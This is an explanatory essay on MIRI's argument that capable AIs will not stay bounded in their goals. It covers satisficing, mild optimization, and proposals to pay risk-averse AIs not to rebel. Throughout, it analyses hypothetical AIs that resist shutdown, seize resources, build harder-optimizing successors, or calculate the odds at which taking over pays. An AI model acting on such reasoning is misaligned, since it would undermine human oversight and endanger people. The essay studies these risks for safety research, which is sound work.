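# MIRI's view that capable AIs will not stay bounded in their demands

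## What do Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI claim about AIs with limited goals?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research and advocacy group that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Nate Soares was its president when he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

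Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI able to do very hard things is unlikely to stay content with limited results, effort or resources. They usually illustrate this with a very capable AI that is asked to paint one car pink. A human painter would stop once the car was painted, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI of superhuman ability, built with anything like present methods, would probably carry on. It might put more and more effort into making sure that the car was pink and stayed pink. Or it might turn out to want other things as well, at least one of which it could always use more of.

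The claim applies only to very capable systems. Nobody at MIRI doubts that a spraying robot in a car factory stops when the car is done. In 2021 conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about limited systems, Yudkowsky joked that he could build a very safe rock, if only a rock could save the world. MIRI thinks the problem comes with the abilities that make an AI worth building.

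### The basic terms

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as wanting something if it behaves as though it does, meaning that it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. Their argument does not depend on the AI having feelings.

Decision theorists describe such steering with numbers. An agent's *utility* for an outcome measures how much the agent prefers it, and *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to every outcome in which the car is pink by evening and 0 to every other. A plan that works with probability 0.96 then has an expected utility of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.96. A more elaborate plan, with a second painter standing by, works with probability 0.99,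 so its expected utility is 0.99. A *maximizer*, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, picks the elaborate plan despite the extra wages, because its utility depends only on the color of the car. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it could accept either plan.

An agent can have a small goal and still be a maximizer, and much of the dispute depends on this distinction. Yudkowsky wrote at length about AI for Arbital, a website of the mid-2010s. Its article *Task (AI goal)* uses an example from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The job has one location and a deadline, and a few buckets of water seem enough to earn the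 top score. A maximizing broomstick would still keep pouring, because it could never be completely sure that the cauldron was full.

Two further terms describe what MIRI once hoped to build. A *Task AGI* is a general AI (one that can handle most kinds of intellectual work) meant to carry out limited jobs set by its users. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that pursues long-term aims of its own accord. One attraction of a Task AGI is that it can ask its user questions before and during the job. An AI that uses *mild optimization* does the job adequately and stops, without trying to "max out the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score", as Arbital's *Mild optimization* page puts it. A safe car-painting AI would need separate limits on the size of its job and the intensity of its search.

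### "Made out of atoms"

The best-known sentence in this literature comes from Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky had circulated a draft on 4 June 2006, in an email headed *Two draft papers*. In the printed chapter, he wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but "you are made out of ...". People often quote a variant that begins "The AI does not hate you".

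The sentence comes from a passage about an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky supposes that such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit whatever target it was optimizing for. People would not survive unless the AI gave some weight to what happened to them when it chose the new arrangement. The scenario involves no malice. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky says in similar terms that natural selection is not friendly, does not hate anyone, and will not leave anyone alone. The same description appears in an August 2006 draft that MIRI hosts in Korean translation.

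Yudkowsky and Soares have since used chimpanzees as a comparison in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also from the book's supplement. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, they write, even though many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wishes them harm. They attribute this to people's demand for land and wood in the places where chimpanzees live. Soares argued similarly on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

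The argument assumes that the AI is indifferent to people and that it has a use for the matter they are made of or depend on. Critics of the first assumption may hope that an AI would care about people a little, enough to leave them a planet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Chapter 5* that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount. They add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so the AI would have no practical reason to keep them either.

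The second premise matters more here, and the famous sentence does not establish it. An AI could be wholly indifferent to people, want one pink car, have one, and want nothing more. It would have no use for anybody's atoms, so its indifference would be harmless. The 2008 passage leaves out this possibility because the AI in it is already remaking the solar system by the time the sentence appears.

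A later restatement also assumes an unlimited goal. In a blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered a list of propositions that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. One is that a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, need not hate a person to hurt them, since leaving them alive means forgoing the paperclips their atoms could have become. This follows for an agent that by definition wants unlimited paperclips, but most of what people would ask of an AI looks nothing like that. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to reach the same conclusion about the AI with one car to paint.

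### From research problem to reason for halting

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considers a strategy of building AIs that choose not to increase their capabilities past a fixed point. He argues that this would not help, because somebody else would build an AI without the cap. Unless the capped AIs were strong enough to defeat or prevent the uncapped ones, they would "cancel out of the equation", and developers would keep building AIs until they produced a superintelligence, good or bad. He does not predict in the chapter that the capped AIs would break their own limits.

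In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), published on Arbital, Yudkowsky tried to work out how to build a bounded AI that was useful. The Arbital pages on tasks and on mild optimization belong to the same effort. He reported that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on such systems. The overall problem, as he described it, was to design an AGI that people could trust to "just paint the damn cars pink" (meaning all the cars on Earth), and most of the difficulty was in the word "just". An AI might fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars. It might paint everything in sight in case some of it counted as a car, or use cheaper white paint and shine a pink light on it. It might do the job properly with nanomachines that went on copying themselves afterwards, or build a second AI that did any of these things.

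Yudkowsky wanted an abort button that would stop the nanomachines as well as the AI. He also wanted an AI that did not want to improve itself or control more resources than the painting required, and that would ask its user before acquiring any it did need. The page lists mild optimization as one of several open problems, alongside *low impact*, which means that an AI should change as little of the world as it can apart from the task. He thought each would make up for a weakness in the other. An AI that minimized its impact as hard as it could would look for every loophole in the definition of impact, and might freeze everything within reach to keep it from changing. A milder one would get its impact fairly low and stop there. The unsolved part was how to describe mildness so that the AI would not approve of building another system that optimized harder.

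MIRI made mild optimization part of a formal agenda in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, including mild optimization, and grouped them around two obstacles. The first was specifying the right objective, and the second was designing systems that avoid bad side effects even when the objective is slightly wrong. Mild optimization was meant to help with the second. If a goal contains a mistake, an AI that pursues it moderately is less likely to find a course of action that makes the mistake fatal.

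Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Yudkowsky's page. He proposed that an AI treat the request "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps its user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, so the AI would learn to avoid them in the same way it learns everything else. Nobody would have to define impact or mildness in advance. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky differed because Yudkowsky did not expect such things to be easy to learn and so wanted researchers to solve them directly. Developers have since mostly taken Christiano's approach and train their models on human judgments of behavior, which is partly why the argument has moved from the design of goals to the effects of training.

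By 2021 the plan for limited tasks had become close to a last resort. Yudkowsky told Ngo that in the best case a few developers would have three months to two years to use an AGI for a single "pivotal act", one that would stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroyed the world. He said they should choose the least dangerous act that would achieve this. He endorsed some ways of limiting the AI, such as restricting how much it can attend to at once, but did not think all of them together would make it safe.

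The 2025 supplement discusses limited goals in terms of laziness. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will not want lazy AIs because they make less money, that nobody knows how to give an AI any disposition that would reliably survive into superintelligence, and that laziness looks especially hard to instill. Even if developers overcame these obstacles, they add, a lazy AI could still hand its work to a harder-working one. In the longer *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a large international project that trains an AI to avoid excess effort, and predict that the result would be a "surface patch". They say they have more hope in the proposals in the book's penultimate chapter for shutting down the development of superintelligent AI, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that halting a technology "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy".

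Yudkowsky and Soares base this change of mind mainly on a lesson they draw from the research so far, not on a theorem about mild optimization. The lesson is that moderation keeps turning out to be more complicated and less stable to build than plain striving. This is only one part of their case for a halt, so someone could reject everything they believe about lazy AIs and still share their conclusion, or accept those beliefs and reject the conclusion. A reviewer for Lawfare, who thought the book's thesis unproven, identified other questions as the open ones: how hard alignment is in general, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

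### Limits of the claim, and three questions

Yudkowsky does not claim that a mild superintelligence is impossible. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and imagined a "Textbook From 100 Years In The Future" containing the simple, robust methods that a mature science would have found. He said one could use it to write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Presumably one could also use it to build an AI that paints one car and stops. Later in the same exchange, he said he was largely concerned with what happens first, especially if AGI arrives soon enough to resemble present machine learning. Likewise, the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is about a superintelligence that someone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques". A theoretical example of a stable, moderate agent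 would therefore not refute the forecast unless developers could also train such an agent.

He has also asked people not to summarize the 2021 conversations by naming his "main idea" or "primary argument". He explained that he answers whatever the other person doubts, and that different people get stuck in different places, so a summary should report that he gave a certain reply to a certain question. The request is reasonable, and it means that refuting one of the arguments does not refute the rest, nor do the rest strengthen a weak one.

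Those arguments address three different questions. The first is whether an AI's goals can be satisfied, so that past some point more resources are of no use to it. The reasoning about the never-quite-certain broomstick and Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* are both about this question. The second is whether a rule of settling for "good enough" will last once the AI can rewrite itself or build other AIs. Yudkowsky uses the name "other-izer" for the missing piece, a still-unknown decision rule that would neither maximize nor satisfice. The third is what kind of agent training on hard tasks produces, which is the main subject of the 2021 conversations. Decision theory cannot settle this question, because a proof that maximizers never finish would not show whether anyone will build one.

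## Can an AI's goals be fully satisfied?

An AI may never finish pursuing a goal, even one with a maximum score. If its utility is 1 when a particular car is pink by evening and 0 otherwise, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. A maximizer therefore prefers a plan that works with probability 0.9999 to one that works with probability 0.999. It prefers the more reliable plan even if that plan takes every paint factory in the country, because its utility function does not count the resources used.

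### The cauldron that is never certainly full

Soares explained the problem in a talk at Google by imagining Mickey Mouse's broomstick as a computer program. The program has a function that scores outcomes, a routine that predicts the score of each available action, and a search that picks an action with a relatively high predicted score. Soares called the search "sorta-argmax" because checking every action would take any real machine too long.

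A broomstick that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, will look for ways to use them to raise that probability, even though nothing in this program rewards extra buckets. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broomstick fetches more water. Shutting it down would also lower the expected score, so a broomstick clever enough to notice this has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

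Suppose, for illustration, that painting the car succeeds with probability 0.9 and that each further precaution removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The probability rises to 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero, so the AI always has a reason to take another precaution. More generally, Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that if an AI can always expect a slightly better result by spending one more erg (a very small unit of energy), it will want to use up all the energy in the universe.

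The argument assumes that some further action would help on balance, but often none would. If an AI whose goal is a pink car tried to seize a paint factory, it would attract the police, who might impound the car. A maximizer takes that risk into account, so a weak AI's best chance of a pink car may be to paint it and do nothing more. The argument applies only to an AI so capable that grabbing more resources is unlikely to backfire.

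### Charging the AI for effort

An obvious fix is to penalize effort. Suppose the designers subtract 0.0001 from the AI's utility for each precaution it takes. The third precaution raises the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009, which exceeds the penalty. The fourth would add only 0.00009, less than the penalty. The AI therefore stops at 0.9999, though it is still fully maximizing expected utility. So whether an expected utility maximizer strives endlessly depends on what its utility function includes.

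But the designers now have to correctly measure what they want to penalize. Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that a maximizer would exploit any loophole in a measure of impact. If the penalty covers only the electricity that the AI draws from its own meter, a fourth precaution that runs on the neighbor's supply incurs no penalty. It adds 0.00009, so the AI takes it and then looks for a fifth. Soares made a similar point in his talk, citing Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values.

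This matters more the harder the AI searches for exceptions. A rough penalty might work well for a system that considers a few hundred ordinary plans. Designers could instead build a satisficer, an AI that settles for a good enough outcome, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that "satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium".

### One unlimited want among many

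Nobody writes a modern AI's utility function by hand, and the AI will probably end up with a jumble of wants. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes it harder to satisfy, because a single open-ended want is enough to make its preferences insatiable overall. In the supplement, they compare a person's desire for oxygen with the desire to improve the world. A diver who runs short of air will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen canisters at home. The desire to improve the world has no such stopping point, so a person with both desires can never be fully satisfied.

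Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between a satiable want and an insatiable one. The satiable want yields 1 unit of utility from the first unit of resources and nothing after that, while the insatiable want yields 0.001 for every unit it receives. The AI gets the most utility by giving one unit to the satiable want and the other 99 to the insatiable one, for a total of 1.099. It would divide the resources the same way if the insatiable want yielded only a millionth per unit. The low weight makes the AI meet the satiable want first, but the remaining 99 units still go to the insatiable one because they would add no utility anywhere else.

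This result depends on three assumptions that are not stated in the example. The first is that the two wants are separable, so the AI adds them up. This would not be true of an AI that cared about extra resources only when its users had agreed to hand them over. The second is that the insatiable want extends across all of space and time. A gardener may never be satisfied with the garden and still have no interest in land in the next county. The third is that the AI can take the 100 units without effort or risk. If it counted the effort or risk of acquiring each unit as a loss of 0.002, it would leave all 99 alone.

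Yudkowsky argues for the assumption about reach in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He says that a utility function covering the AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to bound it in space, time and effort. If training produces a hundred uncontrolled pieces of utility function, he expects at least one to be unbounded. If each piece has an independent 5 percent chance of being unbounded, the chance that at least one is unbounded is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. That falls to 63 percent if the chance for each piece is 1 percent, and to under 10 percent if it is 0.1 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the chance for each piece, which nobody has measured, and on the pieces being independent, which is doubtful when one training process shapes them all.

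People who call themselves unambitious look like counterexamples. Yudkowsky and Soares report in the supplement that they ask such people what they would do with a friendly genie that granted wishes and listed every side effect in advance, and whether anyone could talk them into wiping out malaria. In the sunlight essay, Yudkowsky argues that nobody has ever offered these people the universe, so their failure to ask for it proves little. That is partly fair, but someone who would accept a cure for malaria that required nothing of them might still refuse to start a war for it.

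An AI might also want to protect a goal it has already achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it wants the car to stay red until the end of time, it has a use for any amount of matter, since it could build defenses against aliens who might show up millions of years from now. This is the probability argument with a much later deadline. If the paint has a one-in-a-million chance of being damaged each year, the car is almost certain to be red tomorrow but has only about a 37 percent chance of staying red for a million years.

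The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued, in an online discussion of how AIs would respond to threats, that an AI can "bank" almost any goal, meaning achieve it in a way that nobody can later undo. An AI that wants to create paperclips banks each one by making it. One that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 can launch some into space. By this standard, the goal that something be pink by evening is banked once evening comes, but the goal that it be red forever is never fully banked. Whether an AI has a reason to fortify the solar system may therefore depend on a detail of its goal that its developers never thought about.

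### Why an AI that wants more might still not rebel

These arguments show that an AI would have some use for further resources, but not how much it would risk to get them. Suppose that an AI which cooperates with people has a 0.99 probability of getting what it wants. If it tries to seize power, that probability rises to 0.9999 if it succeeds and falls to zero if it fails. With a chance q of success, an AI that rebels has a 0.9999 × q probability of getting what it wants. This exceeds 0.99 only when q is above 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 99.01 percent. The AI would therefore turn down a 98 percent chance of controlling everything, even though it would prefer to have that control.

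The small insatiable want changes this calculation if a takeover would bring enough resources. Suppose cooperation brings the AI from the earlier example one unit of resources, and a successful takeover brings the rest.

| What the AI wants | Utility if it cooperates | Utility if it takes over | It rebels if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pink car | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 99.01% |
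| One satiable want, plus 0.001 per extra unit, with 100 units in all | 1 | 1.099 | 91% |
| The same wants, with a million units in all | 1 | about 1,001 | 0.1% |

So how fast the value of extra resources falls matters more than whether it ever reaches zero. Thornley and William MacAskill, also a philosopher, base a safety proposal on this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They suggest training AIs toward the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This function never stops rising, so the AI is insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. But the function's value can never exceed 1, and it already reaches 0.98 at $400.

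Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that people have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5 × 1, however much the AI could win. The offer is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when the payment x is about $394. At a 10 percent discount rate, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. With the same odds, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand at least about 98 percent of the universe.

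Some evidence suggests that developers can train this attitude to a degree. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent with this utility function. They put a description in the prompt of a frozen copy of a model, then trained the model to give the same answers without the prompt. They tested four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on hypothetical gambles, such as a sure $40 against an even chance of $100. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, their best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, against 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on gambles near the tipping point, and all four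 models became more inclined toward short-sighted rewards. None of the models was capable of a takeover, so the experiment leaves open whether the attitude would hold in an AI that was.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes that developers satisfy an AI's existing wants when doing so is easy. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen compares such wants to hunger, which drives people to steal when they cannot eat but is otherwise compatible with being a good person. For example, an AI might want a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it the top score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control. The score would go into a training update that they never apply to the deployed model. To decide how much to give the AI, they would offer it real choices until they found a guaranteed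 reward it valued as much as a 99 percent chance of the easily provided thing it wanted most.

An AI with only easily satisfied wants would then rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep satisfying them. If it is 90 percent confident that they will, the threshold falls to about 89 percent. Mallen also worries about AIs that have ambitious wants alongside easily satisfied ones. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is ambitious, satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part to determine its behavior, although by rebelling the AI would still risk losing what the developers give it. Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering charity donations among other things, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own.

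Mallen concedes that satiation is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. Thornley and MacAskill accept the same limit for AIs that are nearly certain of winning. At a 99.9 percent chance of success, even the AI that wants one pink car gains by rebelling. The gain is under 0.01, but any gain is enough reason for a maximizer to rebel. Both proposals are meant for the period before such AIs exist, when developers might pay weaker ones to reveal their aims and help with safety research.

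Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly writing about the later period. They add that an AI with limited wants may still see people as a danger, since people could build a rival superintelligence. In the terms used above, this lowers the value of cooperating. If the AI thinks a rival has a 20 percent chance of ruining its plans, cooperation is worth about 0.8, and the AI will rebel once its odds of success reach four to one. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI content with a few solar systems would still start its work on Earth.

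### A gap in the shell

People who expect a powerful AI to want a great deal sometimes hope that it will overlook Earth because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky argues against this hope in the sunlight essay. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and captures its light, and calculates how much sunlight they would lose by leaving a gap for Earth.

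Earth blocks sunlight over a disk of area πr², where r is its radius, about 6.4 million meters. At Earth's distance d, about 150 billion meters, the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share of the light is therefore r²/(4d²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this share to $77.18, the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 just because he can afford it.

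Arnault might pay that much for something he wanted, but Yudkowsky says this depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to." He also rejects the idea that people could trade for the sunlight. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. It does not show that people would produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence would. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many were sent to the glue factory because their labor was worth less than their hay cost.

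The essay also relies on what Yudkowsky calls an "implicit lemma", that at least one superintelligence will want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. The Arnault comparison shows only that such an AI would have no reason to make an exception for Earth unless it cared about something there, so it does not support the lemma.

### Would an AI care about people slightly?

An AI would not have to care much about a living Earth to spare it. Suppose its utility rises in proportion to the sunlight it uses, reaching 1 when it uses all of the Sun's output, and a living Earth adds some further amount. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that output, so the AI would let this light through if a living Earth added more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to its utility. This holds even though it would otherwise want all the sunlight. Whether it spares Earth therefore depends on what it values, and proving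 that its other wants were insatiable would not show that it would destroy Earth. Merely keeping humans alive could take even less sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Christiano had made this point to Soares in 2023, in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to the confident claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He argued that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has seen, would devote well over a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures. He saw no basis for near-certainty that AIs would devote less than a trillionth. He added that the messier an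 AI's preferences are, the more likely a few of them are kind.

This reverses the book's argument about insatiable wants. Both arguments rely on the idea that a large and varied collection of wants probably includes at least one of the relevant type. But kindness is harder to get, because it has to be about people and take a form they could live with, while an unlimited want for anything at all makes an AI insatiable. Christiano can answer that AIs learn from human writing and developers reward them for being kind, so kindness is more likely than a random want.

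Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do it in the right way. It might grant every wish at once, for example, in which case only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. He thought that humans who met a young alien species would probably sooner try to teach it friendship than simply give it what it asked for. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness involves asking, and that most people who wanted to help some creatures would change their plan if the creatures hated it.

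Yudkowsky and Soares extend Soares's answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's supplement. They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They expect its other preferences to distort this one, much as people who love nature might still edit out the parasites. The AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and the examples show that slight care could go wrong in many ways but not how likely any of them is. Christiano's point about asking also covers several of the cases, since people could tell the AI that they did not want to live by the values of the 2020s. Even if the AI listened, Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining humanity to a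 billionth of the universe would be a tragedy in itself.

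## Would an AI that settles for "good enough" stay that way?

Designers who cannot be sure of giving an AI a modest goal might instead build a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, it approves any policy, or plan of action, whose expected utility is at least that high. In Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, Yudkowsky grants that satisficing is more realistic than maximizing, since an agent with limited computing power cannot work out the expected utility of every possible action. He still thinks it unsuitable for a real AGI.

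Suppose again that the AI's utility is 1 if the car is pink by evening and 0 otherwise. An ordinary paint job that works with probability 0.96 passes the threshold. A plan that takes over every paint factory in the country and works with probability 0.99999999 also passes. The AI could also use a plan that works with probability 0.98, but run it only 97 percent of the time and otherwise do nothing, for an expected utility of 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951. This also passes, even though it raises the chance of failure from 2 to about 5 percent and gains nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people would be disturbed to find an otherwise well-behaved AI acting this way.

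An AI that only needs its expected utility to reach a threshold can accept strange gambles if utility has no upper limit. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a reader considered an AI that wants an expected total of 9 paperclips. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so the AI could accept it and almost certainly end up with none. Another reader asked whether the AI could also be required to keep its expected utility above the threshold in future. The reply was that the AI could then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no bad news would ever reach it and lower its expected utility.

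### How a satisficer can approve a maximizer

Suppose the car-painting AI could also rewrite itself as a maximizer with the same goal. It would score this option by the probability that the car ends up pink if a maximizer takes over. The ordinary paint job works with probability 0.96, and a maximizer with the same information would choose that plan or a better one. The option therefore scores at least 0.96, minus any loss from the risks of rewriting. If that loss is under 0.01, the option scores above 0.95 and the satisficer approves it. The same reasoning applies to building a separate maximizer and leaving the job to it.

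Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it would approve of building or becoming an agent that decides the same way. It is *reflectively stable* if the agent would also reject switching to a different way of deciding. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because both another satisficer and a maximizer can meet a satisficer's threshold.

Preventing the AI from rewriting its own code would not fully solve this. Yudkowsky points out that a satisficer might still create maximizing parts in its own thinking or the world around it. For example, it may rank twenty acceptable suppliers while planning the paint job, and taking the top one is as easy as picking one at random.

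He also considers a *meliorizer*, which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. A meliorizer with a 0.96 plan would switch to a 0.97 plan but never to the wasteful lottery. It can approve of becoming another meliorizer, so it is reflectively consistent. But becoming a maximizer may have higher expected utility, in which case its rule favors the change. A meliorizer therefore has more reason to escalate than a satisficer, whose rule permits either choice.

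The unsolved "other-izer" problem is to find a rule that avoids these faults. The rule must work for an agent with limited computing power, be acceptable in a Task AGI, and be reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. Yudkowsky would also like it to have an adjustable setting for how hard the AI optimizes, and that setting would have to survive any rewriting.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares retell the argument with a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all their work. They write that a lazy AI would not even mind modifying itself to "cure" its laziness, if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do it. Someone who hates work has a positive reason to create such a servant, but they are in effect minimizing their own effort, which makes them a maximizer of leisure. Yudkowsky and Soares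 also consider a person who merely does what a job takes and then stops. This person is closer to a satisficer but has a much weaker reason to delegate, because they might find creating the servant about as easy as doing the work.

### Which acceptable option would it choose?

A satisficer that would approve of becoming a maximizer would usually approve of other plans too. If the ordinary paint job is the first acceptable plan it finds, it can paint the car without thinking about rewriting itself. Predicting that it will escalate requires a further premise about how it chooses among acceptable options. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists a 2015 post by Armstrong whose title fits this point, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

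In the 2011 post, Armstrong first argued that a maximizer of some utility function produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would, because a satisficer sometimes makes a worse decision, though he made an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. Higher expected utility alone would not give a satisficer a reason to change if it already expects to meet its threshold. Armstrong added that if the satisficer's plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, then becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer handle the plan is "the easier way to go". That may be true of curing cancer, but an AI that has to paint one car would probably find it easier to use a spray gun than to rewrite itself.

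A reader of the post described a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

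The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. Another reader noted that if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. She would then behave like a maximizer, at least on this show. The example also depends on her target being equal to the best result she can get. With a target of 8.5, she would not need to rewrite herself. Designers who want a satisficer to remain one therefore have a reason to set its threshold well below what it can achieve, but the tasks MIRI has in mind may make that difficult.

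In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner took a different approach, defining a satisficer as an agent that picks at random from all the outcomes above its threshold and asking where such an agent tends to end up. For example, a robot can take cherries now or walk to a second stall that sells apples and bananas. If only one of the three fruits is good enough for it, the robot goes to the second stall in two of the three possible cases. By the same reasoning, if being shut down leads to one outcome and staying on leaves a thousand available, the robot has a reason to stay on in 1,000 of 1,001 cases.

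Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalized this in a peer-reviewed paper. They found that decision procedures tend to seek power if they are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing a setting such as the utility function can redirect them to other outcomes. The result covers satisficers, maximizers and even agents that minimize expected utility. If the assumptions hold, a satisficer might seek power without ever becoming a maximizer, which is a more serious problem for limited AIs than the one Armstrong described.

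The random choice has to be among outcomes, though, and the agent has to be able to steer toward the one it picks. If Pac-Man picks a random final position in the game and heads for it, he usually has to survive the first level, whereas if he just moves at random, the ghosts soon eat him. An AI that tries ordinary actions and stops at the first good enough one is not picking an outcome and steering toward it. The result also counts possible utility functions without measuring how likely developers are to produce each one. Inferring "probably" from "most variants" requires assuming that the variants are about equally likely, but developers use training to try to make some much more likely than others. Turner has since described the usual worries about utility maximization as subtly misguided, though he still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that care about particular outcomes.

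The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that to show AIs would disempower humanity, one must show that they want power enough to accept that result. He examines an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents, and expects many of his criticisms to apply to later versions. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A satisficer whose utility function covered only the color of a car would have no such concerns, so the objection applies mainly to AIs with broader values.

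There is a little evidence on how current models behave when they can change themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, and let them decide when to stop. Their behavior generally depended more on the model than on which of three aims it had. A Claude model trying to improve itself usually behaved more like a Claude model pursuing happiness than like GPT-4o trying to improve itself. None of the models was following a formal threshold rule, and rewriting a prompt is a much milder change than rewriting a decision procedure. But the experiment suggests that how an AI uses such permission depends heavily on the dispositions it already has.

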